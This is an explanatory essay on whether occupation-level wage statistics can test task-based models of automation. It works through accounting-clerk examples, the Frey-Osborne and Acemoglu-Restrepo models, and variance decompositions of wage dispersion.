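# Testing task-level models of automation with wage data for whole occupations

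## Tasks, occupations and wage dispersion

Task-based models of automation describe production as a set of tasks that firms divide among workers and machines. Economists use them to predict which work machines will take over and how the pay of the people who did it will change. The most readily available data for checking these predictions are government wage statistics, which record pay by occupation. But each occupation combines many tasks in proportions that nobody measures directly, so the spread of wages within an occupation is a poor test of a task-level model.

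Accounting clerks, for example, held about 1.5 million jobs in the United States in 2025, with median pay of $50,670 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* (2026). The lowest-paid tenth earned less than $36,000 and the highest-paid tenth more than $74,550. Some clerks keep an organization's entire books, while others, typically in larger companies, handle one part of the work, such as accounts payable. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists 28 tasks for the occupation in its own *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, including matching order forms with invoices, reconciling discrepancies and preparing payroll.

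Suppose firms buy software that matches invoices with orders. Before then, some clerks spent most of the day matching invoices, some spent an hour a week on it, and some never did it. A task-level model predicts what happens to the pay for matching invoices. But the government publishes a median and a few percentiles for all 1.5 million clerks, including those whose work has not changed.

A task is a unit of work activity that produces something. *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise* (Autor, 2024) distinguishes a task from a skill, which is a worker's expertise in performing tasks. A job is one worker's position, and an occupation is a category in official statistics that groups jobs with similar tasks. A task share is the fraction of working time that a worker, or the average worker in an occupation, spends on a task. Task pay is what a given worker earns for an hour of a given task.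 Bundling means that one worker must perform several tasks together and receives one wage for all of them.

The hourly wage is then an average of task pay, weighted by task shares:

w = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ

Here each s is a task share, each p is the pay for that task, and the shares add up to one. A clerk who spends 40% of the week matching invoices at $18 an hour and 60% reconciling accounts at $28 earns $24 an hour. A colleague who splits the week evenly between matching at $20 and reconciling at $28 also earns $24 an hour. The payroll shows $24 for both, and usually nobody observes the task shares or task pay on the right-hand side.

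### The basic task model

The model in its current form goes back to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, in which Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers replace workers in mental or manual tasks that follow explicit rules and complement workers in nonroutine problem-solving and complex communication. In *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, Acemoglu and Autor (2011) proposed a more general version, in which the model itself determines which workers do which tasks and machines can take over tasks from people.

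In task-level models, output requires many tasks, and each task goes to the worker or machine that can do it most cheaply, which depends on comparative advantage. A senior clerk may be quicker than a junior one at both posting entries and settling disputes with suppliers, but if the senior clerk's lead is larger in disputes, the firm does best to give the posting to the junior. Automation moves a task from labor to capital when a machine becomes the cheapest way to do it.

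Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) distinguish automation from technologies that make workers more productive in the tasks they already have, those that make capital more productive, and those that create new tasks. Early research on wage inequality assumed that all technology augments workers or capital, and *Tasks at Work* (2026), a later version of the same chapter, traces some of that literature's main conclusions to this assumption. A better spreadsheet, for example, helps the clerk reconcile more in an hour, while matching software takes over one of the clerk's tasks.

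A simple version of the model fits on one line. The Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne, in *The Future of Employment* (2013), wrote it, in slightly different notation, as

Q = (S + C)^(1−β) × N^β

where Q is output, S is labor in tasks that computers can do, C is computer capital, N is labor in tasks that computers cannot do, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the second kind of task. Because S and C simply add up, a unit of one replaces a unit of the other. As long as firms use both, a worker doing an automatable task can earn no more than the equivalent computer capital costs. When computing gets cheaper, pay for those tasks falls with it. Firms also buy more computing, which makes each hour of the remaining human tasks more productive, so pay for those rises. With β at one half, a 20% fall in the price of computing cuts pay for the automatable tasks by 20% and raises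 pay for the others by 25%.

Suppose three equally able clerks spend 80%, 50% and 20% of their time on automatable tasks, and their employers hold each clerk's mix fixed. At first, automatable and other tasks both pay $24 an hour, so all three clerks earn $24. After the price of computing falls, automatable tasks pay $19.20 and other tasks pay $30, so the clerks earn $21.36, $24.60 and $27.84. Wages within the occupation have spread out, even though each kind of task pays all three clerks the same rate.

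In Frey and Osborne's presentation of the model, workers move their hours toward the tasks that now pay better, which would close the pay gap between identical workers. Bundling can prevent this by fixing the mix of tasks in an occupation. Autor and Thompson (2026) note in *Expertise* that the standard models assign tasks one by one, and they instead treat an occupation as a set of tasks that a worker must perform in full. How automating one task affects an occupation's pay then depends on how much expertise that task required compared with the tasks that remain.

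### Measuring the spread of wages

Wage dispersion is the spread of wages among a group of workers. One measure of it is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If five clerks earn $16, $20, $24, $28 and $32 an hour, their mean wage is $24 and the standard deviation is about $5.66.

Economists more often use the variance of log wages, which is the average squared distance from the mean after taking the natural logarithm of each wage. For these five clerks it is about 0.060. This measure responds to proportional differences between wages instead of dollar differences. If all five get a 10% raise, the standard deviation grows by 10% and the variance of log wages does not change. If each gets $4 more, the standard deviation does not change and the variance of log wages falls to about 0.043. A study of that $4 raise could therefore report that wage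 dispersion fell or stayed the same, depending on the measure.

Percentile gaps compare two points in the wage distribution. O\*NET's *National Wages*, which reproduces government data for 2024, lists the 10th percentile for accounting clerks at $16.64 an hour, the median at $23.66 and the 90th percentile at $34.94. The 90th percentile is 2.1 times the 10th and 1.48 times the median, and the median is 1.42 times the 10th. Percentile gaps can show whether the top or the bottom of the distribution moved, but they miss changes beyond the chosen points.

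Whichever measure a study uses, it also has to choose whose pay to compare. Four levels matter for task models.

| Level | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within a task | Task pay of everyone who does the same task | An hour of invoice matching, for clerks, bookkeepers and office managers |
| Within an occupation | Wages of workers in one official category | All accounting clerks |
| Between occupations | Typical wages of different categories | Median pay of $50,670 for accounting clerks and $83,680 for accountants and auditors |
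| Within a demographic group | Wages of workers who share education, age, sex, ethnicity and migrant status, whatever their occupation | Native-born white women in their thirties with a high school diploma |

These can move in different directions. Among the three clerks above, wages did not vary within either kind of task, before or after computing got cheaper, but the standard deviation of wages within their occupation rose from zero to about $2.65. Members of a demographic group work in different occupations, so the group's wage gaps reflect both which occupations they work in and differences within each one. The gaps may also include rents, the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere.

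The within-occupation and between-occupation parts add up to the total if dispersion is measured as a variance. If five accountants who earn $32, $36, $40, $44 and $48 join the five clerks, the variance within each occupation is 32, the variance between the two averages is 64, and the variance for all ten workers is 96. A third of the dispersion here lies within occupations.

Wage dispersion within occupations is substantial in US data and has grown. In *Composite Sorting*, Boerma, Tsyvinski and colleagues (2024) compared census data for 1980 with a large household survey for 2005 and found that within-occupation variation in earnings rose by 0.21 points, to 0.39. They also note that traditional models, which match each type of worker to a single type of job, imply no wage dispersion within occupations. Differences in tasks may help explain why people with the same occupational title earn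 such different amounts, but so may differences in experience, location, industry and employer.

### Why the statistics use occupations

Official statistics use occupations because employers can report them. *Occupational Employment and Wages* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) describes a survey that samples about 1.1 million establishments and sorts their workers into about 830 occupations under a standard federal classification. Employers know each worker's position and rate of pay, but few could say how many hours a clerk spent on invoices last month, and hardly any set a separate rate for those hours. A common list of occupations also lets the government add up figures from a hospital, a builder and a shop.

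The survey's wage measure includes tips, commissions and production bonuses but leaves out overtime, shift differentials and other bonuses. The survey also excludes the self-employed, so it misses bookkeepers who work for themselves.

*A Task-Based Theory of Occupations* defines an occupation as the bundle of tasks that an economy assigns to one type of worker. Official occupational categories are looser, and the tasks within them change while their names stay the same. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane found that their model could explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand toward college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Changes in tasks within nominally identical occupations accounted for almost half of the explained shift. A study that gave each occupation a fixed set of tasks would have missed this part.

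### An older dispute: how many jobs are at risk?

The choice of unit of analysis has changed a well-known result before. In 2013 Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerization. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first read the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and labeled an occupation automatable only if they considered all of its tasks automatable. They then trained a classifier on these labels, using nine O\*NET variables such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of computerization for 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of jobs in occupations that scored above 0.7. Accounting clerks scored 0.98, so all US accounting clerks counted as at high risk.

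Three years later, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) that workers in the same occupation do different things. They used an international survey of what individuals do at work. They attached Frey and Osborne's scores to the American respondents, estimated how the scores varied with each person's tasks, education, employer and other characteristics, and predicted a new score for each person. On this basis, 9% of US workers had a score of at least 70%. The share also averaged 9% across 21 countries, and ranged from 6% in South Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

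Accounting clerks are one example of an occupation in which jobs seem to differ widely. In one US survey, only 24% of the clerks could do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact, both of which Arntz and colleagues considered hard to automate. In a separate O\*NET survey of the occupation, 21% of respondents described their job as highly automated and 35% as not automated at all.

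It seems clear that the unit of analysis explains much of the difference between the two estimates, since both start from the same judgments about what machines could do. Exactly how much is harder to determine, because Arntz and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the occupation scores, and predictions from such a model usually bunch closer to the middle than the scores themselves. This bunching alone will lower the number of jobs above the 70% cutoff for high risk. The 9% estimate therefore reflects both real differences between workers and a side effect of the method. Frey and Osborne had stated that their probabilities did not capture variation within occupations where computers take over some tasks and free up time for others.

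Both figures are now mainly of historical interest. They rest on opinions from 2013 about the limits of machines, and they describe technical potential, not how many jobs would disappear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of accounting clerks will fall 6% between 2025 and 2035, as software lets fewer people do the same work and the remaining clerks take on more analysis and advice. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, argue that AI agents able to complete a whole workflow undermine the assumption that an occupation survives around the tasks left to people. Their scores depend on assumed adoption rates and include no wage evidence, but their objection is relevant to the choice of tasks as the unit of analysis. If one system closes the monthly books from start to finish, a count of separately automated tasks may understate the effect on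 the bookkeeper's job.

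## A task model that predicts narrower wage gaps, and how it was tested

Cheaper computing widened wage gaps in the example of the three clerks, but a task-level model can also predict narrower gaps. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that firms gain most from automating tasks that pay rents, meaning wages above what the workers could earn elsewhere. Losing these tasks, they argue, narrows the wage gaps among the affected workers. They tested this on US wages from 1980 to 2016, measuring dispersion within demographic groups rather than within occupations.

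### Rents and task pay

The basic version of the model sorts workers into groups whose members are all equally good at any given task. Each group has a base wage, which its members earn in tasks that pay no rent. In slightly simplified notation, task pay is

p = b × μ

where b is the group's base wage and μ is a markup of at least 1 that differs from task to task. If the base wage is $20 an hour and welding has a markup of 1.2, a welder earns $24, of which $4 is rent.

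Rents can come from bargaining, union contracts, licensing rules, norms or the difficulty of supervising some work. In the case of supervision, suppose a worker who shirks can earn a fraction e of the base wage on the side, and the employer catches shirkers with probability P and fires them. To deter shirking, the employer has to pay a markup of 1 + e(1 − P)/P. If e is 0.2, the markup is 1.2 when P is 0.5 and 1.6 when P is 0.25. High pay for a scarce skill is not a rent under this definition, and neither is a compensating differential, the extra pay that makes up for dangerous or unpleasant work.

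Everyone in a group would like a high-rent job, but firms create only as many as are worth the higher wage, and the model assigns workers to them at random. The markups do not respond to automation, so a welder cannot save the job by accepting $21. The results hold if markups adjust partly, but not if they adjust fully.

A firm automates a task if

b × μ / a ≥ k

where a is the amount of the task that a worker completes in an hour and k is what a machine costs per unit of the same task. The left-hand side is the cost of using labor. It includes the rent, so of two tasks that are otherwise alike, the firm gains more from automating the one with the higher markup.

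Automation can be profitable for a firm but wasteful for the economy. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, conference slides on an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2023) compared welding, which pays a 20% rent, with delivery work, which pays none. With a base wage of $20 an hour, a welder earns $24, so a machine that costs $22 for each hour of welding it replaces saves the firm $2. But the displaced welder's hour is worth only $20 in delivery, so the economy loses $2.

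In the same slides, Acemoglu and Restrepo describe a historical case. Specialized tinsmiths with strong bargaining power used to cap cans by hand. Around 1870, canneries introduced a mechanical capper developed by James Cox. Unorganized workers operated it and earned no rent. The machine replaced some of the tinsmiths even though it was less productive than they were. Cannery wages went from clustering at two levels to clustering at one.

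### Why high-rent tasks go first

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that new opportunities to automate are neutral. Within each group, rents in the newly automatable tasks have the same distribution as rents in all of the group's tasks, and they are unrelated to how productive workers or machines are. Without this assumption, inventors might produce machines only for low-rent work, and automation would then hit low-rent tasks whatever firms preferred. Acemoglu and Restrepo also assume that firms find it worthwhile to automate some of the newly automatable tasks but not all of them.

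Suppose half of the newly automatable tasks pay $20 an hour and half pay $26, and workers are equally productive in both. In each half, the cost of a machine that replaces an hour of work is spread evenly between $10 and $30. Firms then automate half of the $20 tasks and 80% of the $26 tasks. The $26 tasks, which are the high-rent ones, make up 50% of the automatable tasks but 62% of the tasks that firms automate.

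The neutrality assumption applies within groups, so one group can still face far more automation than another. It is also stronger than the result requires, since firms will still favor high-rent tasks if opportunities to automate are only slightly more common among low-rent ones. The assumption seems hard to check directly, because nobody observes all the tasks that firms could have automated but did not.

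### From tasks to percentiles

Up to this point the argument concerns tasks. To get a prediction about the wages of workers, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that each worker performs a single task. Each worker's wage is then the pay for one task, and wages vary within a group only because rents do. At any percentile r,

ln w(r) = ln b + ln μ(r)

so the change in the log wage at that percentile is the change in the log base wage plus the change in the log markup.

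In a hypothetical group of ten workers, the base wage is $20. Four earn no rent, and the other six earn between $22 and $30. Firms automate the jobs that pay $26 and $28 but cannot yet automate those that pay $30. The two displaced workers move to jobs that pay no rent. Because more people now compete for the remaining work, the base wage falls by 10%, and pay in every remaining job falls with it.

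| Position in the group | Wage before | Wage after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 4th (lowest) | $20.00 | $18.00 | −10% |
| 5th | $22.00 | $18.00 | −18% |
| 6th | $24.00 | $18.00 | −25% |
| 7th | $26.00 | $19.80 | −24% |
| 8th | $28.00 | $21.60 | −23% |
| 9th and 10th | $30.00 | $27.00 | −10% |

The wage changes form a U when plotted against the percentile. The lowest-paid workers had no rent to lose, so the change at the bottom equals the change in the base wage. Wages fall most in the middle and upper-middle, where good jobs have disappeared. They fall less at the top if some of the highest-rent tasks still can't be automated.

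Each row compares wages at the same position in the ranking, which different workers may hold before and after. The worker who earned $24 kept the same job and now earns $21.60, 10% less, but has moved up from sixth place to eighth. A large fall at the 80th percentile therefore does not mean that everyone who was there took a large cut.

A U-shape also does not narrow every gap. The standard deviation in this group falls from $4.00 to $3.51 and the variance of log wages falls from 0.027 to 0.025, but the gap between the eighth and ninth wages grows from $2 to $5.40. The model most clearly predicts a smaller gap between the lowest and upper-middle wages.

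The prediction would fail if automation hit low-rent jobs instead, because wages in the middle of the group would then rise relative to the bottom, as Acemoglu and Restrepo show in the 2023 slides. The U-shape also conflicts with the common view that technology raises inequality both between groups and within them.

The U-shape depends heavily on the assumption that each worker does a single task. Suppose that each of the ten workers instead spent a tenth of the week in each of the ten jobs, with the same rents, automated tasks and average wage as in the table. All of them would earn $24 before automation and $20.34 after it, so there would be no wage dispersion at either date and no U-shape. Real workers fall somewhere between these extremes, and the effect of automation on dispersion depends on how employers bundle their tasks.

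The model's predictions for average wages do not need the assumption, because an average over all hours does not depend on who works which hours. If groups do not compete with each other for tasks, the change in a group's average log wage is

Δ ln w̄ = (1/λ) Δ ln y − (1/λ) δ − ρδ

where y is the economy's output, δ is the group's task displacement, λ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and ρ is how far the average markup in automated tasks exceeds the group's overall average. Acemoglu and Restrepo set λ at 0.5 and estimate ρ at about 0.35. Losing 10% of its tasks then costs a group 20% of its average wage through lower demand for its labor and another 3.5% through lost rents, before any gain from higher output.

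### Measuring task displacement

Task displacement is the share of a group's work that automation takes over. No dataset records it. The measure comes from *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022). The paper attributes 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to falling relative wages among groups that specialized in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries.

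For each group and industry, the calculation multiplies three numbers: the share of the group that worked in the industry in 1980, the group's concentration in the industry's routine jobs relative to other workers there, and the percentage by which automation reduced the industry's labor share (the fraction of its income that goes to workers). It then adds the results for 49 industries to measure the group's displacement. For example, if 30% of a group worked in an industry where automation cut the labor share by 20%, and the group was 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs as the average worker there, that industry would add 9 percentage points to the group's displacement, before some adjustments.

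Labor shares fall for many reasons, so Acemoglu and Restrepo counted only the decline they could predict from an industry's use of robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery. These three explained half of the differences between industries in how much the labor share fell. They also assumed that automation affected only routine tasks, and that within an industry it displaced every group of workers from those tasks at the same rate.

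Finally, they defined routine jobs as the third of occupations with the most routine content according to O\*NET. This uses occupations as a proxy for tasks and treats each one as either entirely routine or not routine at all. If accounting clerks are in the top third, a clerk who matches invoices all day and a clerk who mostly settles disputes with suppliers count as equally exposed. Moving the cutoff to 25% or 40% of occupations changes the size of the estimates but not their direction. This check cannot show how much of the work in these occupations was routine.

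The researchers calculated displacement for 500 demographic groups, defined by five education levels, two sexes, five age bands, five racial and ethnic categories, and native or immigrant status. Groups in the middle and lower-middle of the 1980 wage distribution lost 15% to 20% of their tasks by 2016, while groups with postgraduate degrees lost few.

### What happened to wages within groups

The wage data come from the 1980 census and household surveys for 2015 to 2017. They give two snapshots of each group and do not follow the same people over time. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how the change in a group's wages varied with its displacement, separately for every fifth percentile from the 5th to the 95th and for the 99th.

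With controls only for industry growth, 10 more points of displacement was associated with a wage decline of 16% to 17.5% between the 5th and 40th percentiles and 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th. The decline at the 99th percentile was about as large as at the bottom, which gives the U-shape that the model predicts.

To estimate the lost rents, they treated the 30th percentile of a group's wages as its base wage and attributed any additional fall in the group's average wage to rents. With their full set of controls, 10 points of displacement was associated with a 15.3% fall in the base wage and a further 3.7% loss from rents (standard error 1.1 points). Rents therefore account for about a fifth of the total fall.

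This number is less firm than the U-shape. Acemoglu and Restrepo describe the results as similar when the base wage is the 20th or 40th percentile. With the 40th, the further loss is 4.1%, but with the 20th it is only 1.9%, with a standard error of 1.6, so it could easily be zero. Most of this drop comes from the control for manufacturing employment. Without that control, the 20th percentile also gives a loss of more than 4%. They consider the control conservative because the disappearance of well-paid factory jobs is part of what they want to explain.

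The 3.7% also depends on how they scaled displacement. They divided it by 1.35 in every industry, assuming that automated tasks paid rents 35% above average. Without this step, the further loss per 10 points would be about 2.7%, but the shape across percentiles would not change.

Compensating differentials, the extra pay workers get for unpleasant jobs, could produce the same pattern. If the well-paid jobs that disappeared were dangerous or exhausting, workers lost money but also escaped the bad conditions. The researchers used a 1977 survey of working conditions to adjust wages for job quality, which reduced the further loss from 3.7% to 2.8%. The survey was too small to score occupations within each industry, so a welder and a bookkeeper in the same industry get the same score. The adjustment therefore probably misses much of the variation in how unpleasant jobs are.

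Minimum wages do not seem to explain the pattern, although a legal floor that holds up pay at the bottom would make the falls higher up look large by comparison. The U-shape remained after controls for the share of each group below the federal minimum of $3.10 in 1980 and for declining unionization. Without the 40 groups with the lowest average wages, the further loss was 4.4%.

Timing is a bigger limitation. When Acemoglu and Restrepo split the period, the further loss per 10 points of displacement was 3.0% for 1980 to 1990 and 0.7% for 1990 to 2016, with a standard error of 1.1 for the later years. They point out that firms should automate the highest-rent tasks first, so the effect should fade. That is consistent with the model, but it means the effect can explain little wage compression after 1990. They also suggest that it helps explain why wage gaps among workers without college degrees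 have stayed flat and then narrowed since the 1990s, which is hard to reconcile with an effect that mostly occurred in the 1980s.

### Moves out of high-rent jobs

Because the percentile estimates show rents only indirectly, through the shape of the wage changes, Acemoglu and Restrepo also tested whether exposed groups moved out of jobs that seemed to pay rents. They gave each combination of industry and occupation a fixed rent score and calculated how much a group's average score changed as its members shifted between jobs.

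The simplest score was what members of the group earned in that industry and occupation in 1980, relative to the group's average. On this measure, 10 points of displacement went with a 3.9% loss of rents, close to the 3.7% from the percentiles. But wages may be high in some jobs because the people in them are more capable. Measuring the pay cuts workers take when they lose one job and find another avoids most of this problem, because it compares each person's pay before and after. A score based on about 37,000 such workers gave a 2.0% loss of rents.

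People also tend to keep jobs that pay rents, but they have no such reason to stay in a job that pays more only because it is unpleasant. Exposed groups moved toward jobs with higher quit rates. The researchers converted quit rates into wages and estimated the loss at 2.8% using moves to other employers and 4.5% using quits into unemployment.

The estimates range widely, from 2% to 4.5%, but all are in the same direction. The evidence from quits and job losses is arguably more persuasive than the U-shape, because it concerns whole jobs and does not rely on the assumption that each worker performs a single task.

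There is also some direct evidence that firms target rents. Labor shares fell more in high-rent industries, whichever of these scores was used to measure rents. But when the researchers counted only the part of the decline they attributed to automation and controlled for manufacturing, the relationship was statistically clear only for the score based on 1980 wages.

Using these estimates in the full model, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980 to automation, with 42 percentage points due to lower demand for the exposed groups' labor and 10 due to lost rents. They also estimate that lost rents offset 60% to 90% of automation's productivity gains. That estimate assumes cost savings of 30%, a figure they took from research on industrial robots and applied to every industry. The estimates have come down since the 2023 slides, in which Acemoglu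 and Restrepo put the rent in automated jobs at 50%, not 35%, and attributed 16 percentage points of the changes in the wage structure to lost rents.

Dizikes (2026), in *Study*, an MIT News article about the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* version, mistakenly attributes about one-fifth of the overall growth in income inequality to lost rents. Lost rents account for one-fifth of automation's effect and about a tenth of the growth in inequality between groups.

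### Differences in productivity

Workers with the same education, age and background are not equally productive, and an obvious objection is that wage gaps within a group reflect ability more than rents. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that this leaves the U-shape intact. They give each worker a productivity level z, so that task pay becomes b × μ × z. A worker who is twice as productive earns twice as much, and the labor cost of a unit of the task stays the same. Firms therefore automate the same tasks as before. At each percentile,

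ln w(r) = ln z(r) + ln b + ln μ(r)

and if the distribution of productivity does not change, z drops out of the change in wages.

This works only if a more productive worker is better at every task by the same proportion. If some members of a group are better at disputes and others at invoices, z is no longer one number. The ranking of workers also has to stay the same, which the paper's supplement states as the condition that a more productive worker always earns more.

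That condition is not quite enough to produce the U-shape, which also requires the larger rents to go to the more productive workers. Suppose that the base wage is $20, a welder with a productivity of 1 earns $24 including a 20% rent, and a driver with a productivity of 1.5 earns $30 with no rent. The more productive worker earns more, as the condition requires. But if a machine takes over the welding and the welder moves to a job without rent, the welder's wage falls to $20 and the gap widens from $6 to $10. Larger rents may often go to more productive workers, since employers can be choosy when many people want the same job, but this is a stronger assumption than the random assignment in the basic model.

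The paper's better answer is its evidence on pay cuts after job loss. These cuts compare the same person's pay before and after losing a job, so differences in ability cannot easily explain why exposed groups left the kinds of jobs whose loss leads to pay cuts.

### Demographic groups are not occupations

None of these results concern wage dispersion within an occupation. The percentiles describe people who share a demographic profile but work in many occupations, and the rent scores track moves between occupations and industries. If software takes over a clerk's invoice matching but the clerk remains a clerk in the same industry, the group's rent score does not change.

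Wage dispersion within groups can change differently from dispersion within occupations. Suppose a group consists of two welders who earn $24 and two drivers who earn $20. A machine replaces one welder, who becomes a driver, and pay in both occupations stays the same. The variance of wages in the group falls from 4 to 3, as the model predicts. But all welders still earn the same wage, and so do all drivers. A researcher who looked for narrower wage gaps within either occupation would find no change and could wrongly reject the model.

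## What wage dispersion within an occupation can and cannot reveal about its tasks

The welders and drivers in that example each did a single task. Most workers do several, so wage dispersion within an occupation depends on how they divide their time as well as on what each task pays.

### The variance of wages

With only two tasks, A and B, the formula for a worker's hourly wage shortens to

w = s·a + (1 − s)·b

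where s is the share of the week that the worker spends on A, and a and b are what an hour of A and an hour of B earn that worker. If everyone in the occupation divides their time in the same way, s is a constant, and the variance of wages is

Var(w) = s² Var(a) + (1 − s)² Var(b) + 2s(1 − s) Cov(a, b)

The two variances on the right measure dispersion within each task. The covariance is positive if people who earn more at A also tend to earn more at B, and negative if they tend to earn less at B.

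The covariance of pay between tasks can affect wage dispersion as much as the variances within tasks. Suppose that everyone splits the week evenly between tasks A and B, and that pay within each task has a standard deviation of $10. If the same people do best at both tasks, by the same amounts, the standard deviation of wages is also $10. If pay in the two tasks is uncorrelated, the standard deviation of wages is $7.07. If every worker's advantage in A is matched by an equal disadvantage in B, everyone earns the same wage and the standard deviation is zero.

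If a machine takes over A, everyone spends the whole week on B, and pay for B does not change, the standard deviation of wages becomes $10 in all three cases. That is no change in one case, a rise from $7.07 in another and a rise from zero in the third, depending on a covariance that payroll data do not show. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of two workers, where the effect of automation on inequality depends on whether skills in different tasks go together and on how the tasks combine to produce output.

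*Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models a worker's log wage as an amount common to the occupation, plus the worker's skill at each task weighted by that task's share, plus a random element. Everyone in an occupation has the same task shares, so wages within it vary only because of differences in skill and the random element.

The opposite simplification is that each task pays everyone the same but workers divide their time differently, as the three clerks did. Then

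Var(w) = (a − b)² Var(s)

and all of the dispersion comes from differences in task shares. If both task pay and task shares vary, but the two are unrelated, the variance is

Var(w) = E[s²] Var(a) + E[(1 − s)²] Var(b) + 2E[s(1 − s)] Cov(a, b) + (ā − b̄)² Var(s)

where E stands for the average across workers, and ā and b̄ are average pay for the two tasks. In practice they are probably related, because employers give more of a task to the people who are good at it, and the formula then needs further terms. It also grows quickly with the number of tasks. For the 28 tasks of accounting clerks, task pay alone has 28 variances and 378 covariances. The wage survey offers a few percentiles.

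### Four ways to divide the same work

Suppose an occupation consists of two tasks, A and B. Task A pays everyone $60 an hour, task B pays everyone $20, and each takes up half of all hours. The average wage is $40 however the workers divide the tasks, but the dispersion of wages depends on how they divide them.

If each worker does only one task, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's model assumes, and all the workers belong to one occupation, the half who do A earn $60 and the half who do B earn $20, so the standard deviation is $20. If everyone splits the week evenly between the tasks, all earn $40 and the standard deviation is zero. If half the workers spend 75% of their time on A and the other half spend 25%, they earn $50 and $30, and the standard deviation is $10. If the specialists belong to two occupations, one for each task, the standard deviation within each occupation is zero.

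Now a machine takes over A, and everyone moves to B, which still pays $20. The table also shows a halfway point, where the machine has taken over A for half the workers in each group and those workers spend all their time on B.

| Division of tasks | Wages before | Standard deviation within occupations: before | Halfway | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in one occupation | $60 and $20 | $20 | $17.32 | $0 |
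| Everyone splits time evenly | $40 | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Half work 75/25, half 25/75 | $50 and $30 | $10 | $12.25 | $0 |
| Specialists in two occupations | $60 and $20 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In every row, the same task-level change lowers the overall mean from $40 to $30 and then to $20, as hours that paid $60 disappear and the people who worked them move to earning $20. But dispersion within occupations falls from beginning to end in only two of the four cases. At the halfway point it has risen in two, fallen in one and stayed at zero in the other. A researcher who expected automation of a well-paid task to compress wages within the occupation would confirm or reject that expectation depending on how employers had bundled the tasks and on the year the data end.

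In the last row, the specialists in A lose $40 an hour and change occupation. They are half of the workers, but no occupation's average wage falls, because the A occupation drops out of the statistics and the average in the B occupation is $20 before and after.

Payroll data cannot show which row applies, either. Wages of $50 and $30 could come from the 75/25 division, or from an occupation in which everyone splits the week evenly between A and B, B pays $20, and A pays half the workers $80 and the other half $40. Pay does not vary within either task in the first case, but it varies widely within A in the second.

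If everyone in an occupation works the same number of hours, the variance of pay across all hours equals the variance of wages between workers plus the average variance of pay within a worker's own week. The standard deviation of pay across hours is therefore at least as large as the standard deviation of wages. In the one-occupation rows of the table, the variance across hours is always 400. For specialists, all of it is between workers. For workers who split their time 75/25, 100 is between workers and 300 is within their weeks, and for those who split their time evenly, all of it is within their weeks. If wages in an occupation are very unequal, some hours must pay much more than others, but this can also be true when wages are equal.

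### Unknown task shares

The examples so far assume known task shares. Uncertainty about the shares affects exposure scores even before wages come in. An occupation's exposure to a technology is

E = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … + sₙeₙ

where each e is the exposure of one task. Without any information on the shares, E can lie anywhere between the lowest and the highest task score. Suppose a technology can perform four of an occupation's ten tasks. A simple count puts exposure at 40%, but the four tasks could take up almost none of the working week or almost all of it.

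Even rough limits on each task's share of time narrow the estimate. If each task takes between 5% and 20% of the week, the four exposed tasks together take at least 20%. They take at most 70%, because the other six take at least 30%. That is still a wide range for a number that many studies treat as a fixed property of the occupation.

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, point out that no source representative of all workers links time use to O\*NET's task categories. Researchers therefore have to estimate the share of time workers spend on each task, and these estimates can matter a lot. For example, *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) estimates that forest and conservation workers spend only about 4% of their time on tasks exposed to AI, because the exposed tasks, such as keeping tallies of trees, are quick.

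### More tasks than wages

Even if each task's exact share of hours were known, task pay could not be calculated from an occupation's average wage. That wage, like a single worker's wage, is an average of task pay, here weighted by each task's share of the occupation's total hours. Each occupation therefore gives only one equation, and for accounting clerks that equation has 28 unknown rates of pay.

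Data on other occupations do not help, because each one adds a single known wage and a new set of tasks whose rates of pay are unknown. O\*NET's *Task Statements* lists 18,838 tasks and links each one to exactly one occupation. The government's wage survey covers about 830 occupations, which leaves roughly 23 unknown rates of pay for every known wage. A survey that followed O\*NET's finer list of about 1,000 occupations would improve that ratio only slightly.

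Published wage percentiles for an occupation are not enough to work out what each of its tasks pays. A clerk at the 90th percentile may do a different mix of tasks from the clerk at the median, and may be paid at different rates for them, so each additional percentile adds new unknowns along with a new wage figure.

The obvious remedy is to group similar tasks. Matching invoices, checking order forms and verifying receipts could all count as checking documents, which many occupations involve. Freund and Mann sort about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 categories this way. That leaves only 38 unknown rates of pay and about 830 average wages from which to estimate them, so a regression of average wages on task shares would produce an estimate for each category.

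But this works only if a category pays the same in every occupation. If an hour of checking documents pays differently in a law firm than in a warehouse, the number of unknowns rises again to as many as 31,540 for 38 categories in 830 occupations.

### Why the same task can pay differently across occupations

The condition holds in the simplest theory of earnings. In the lecture slides *Wage Equations Part 1*, Heckman (2023) describes an economy in which all workers face the same price for each characteristic they bring to work. A worker's earnings are the sum, over all characteristics, of the price times the amount the worker has. If one sector paid more for a skill, people would sell more of it there until the difference disappeared.

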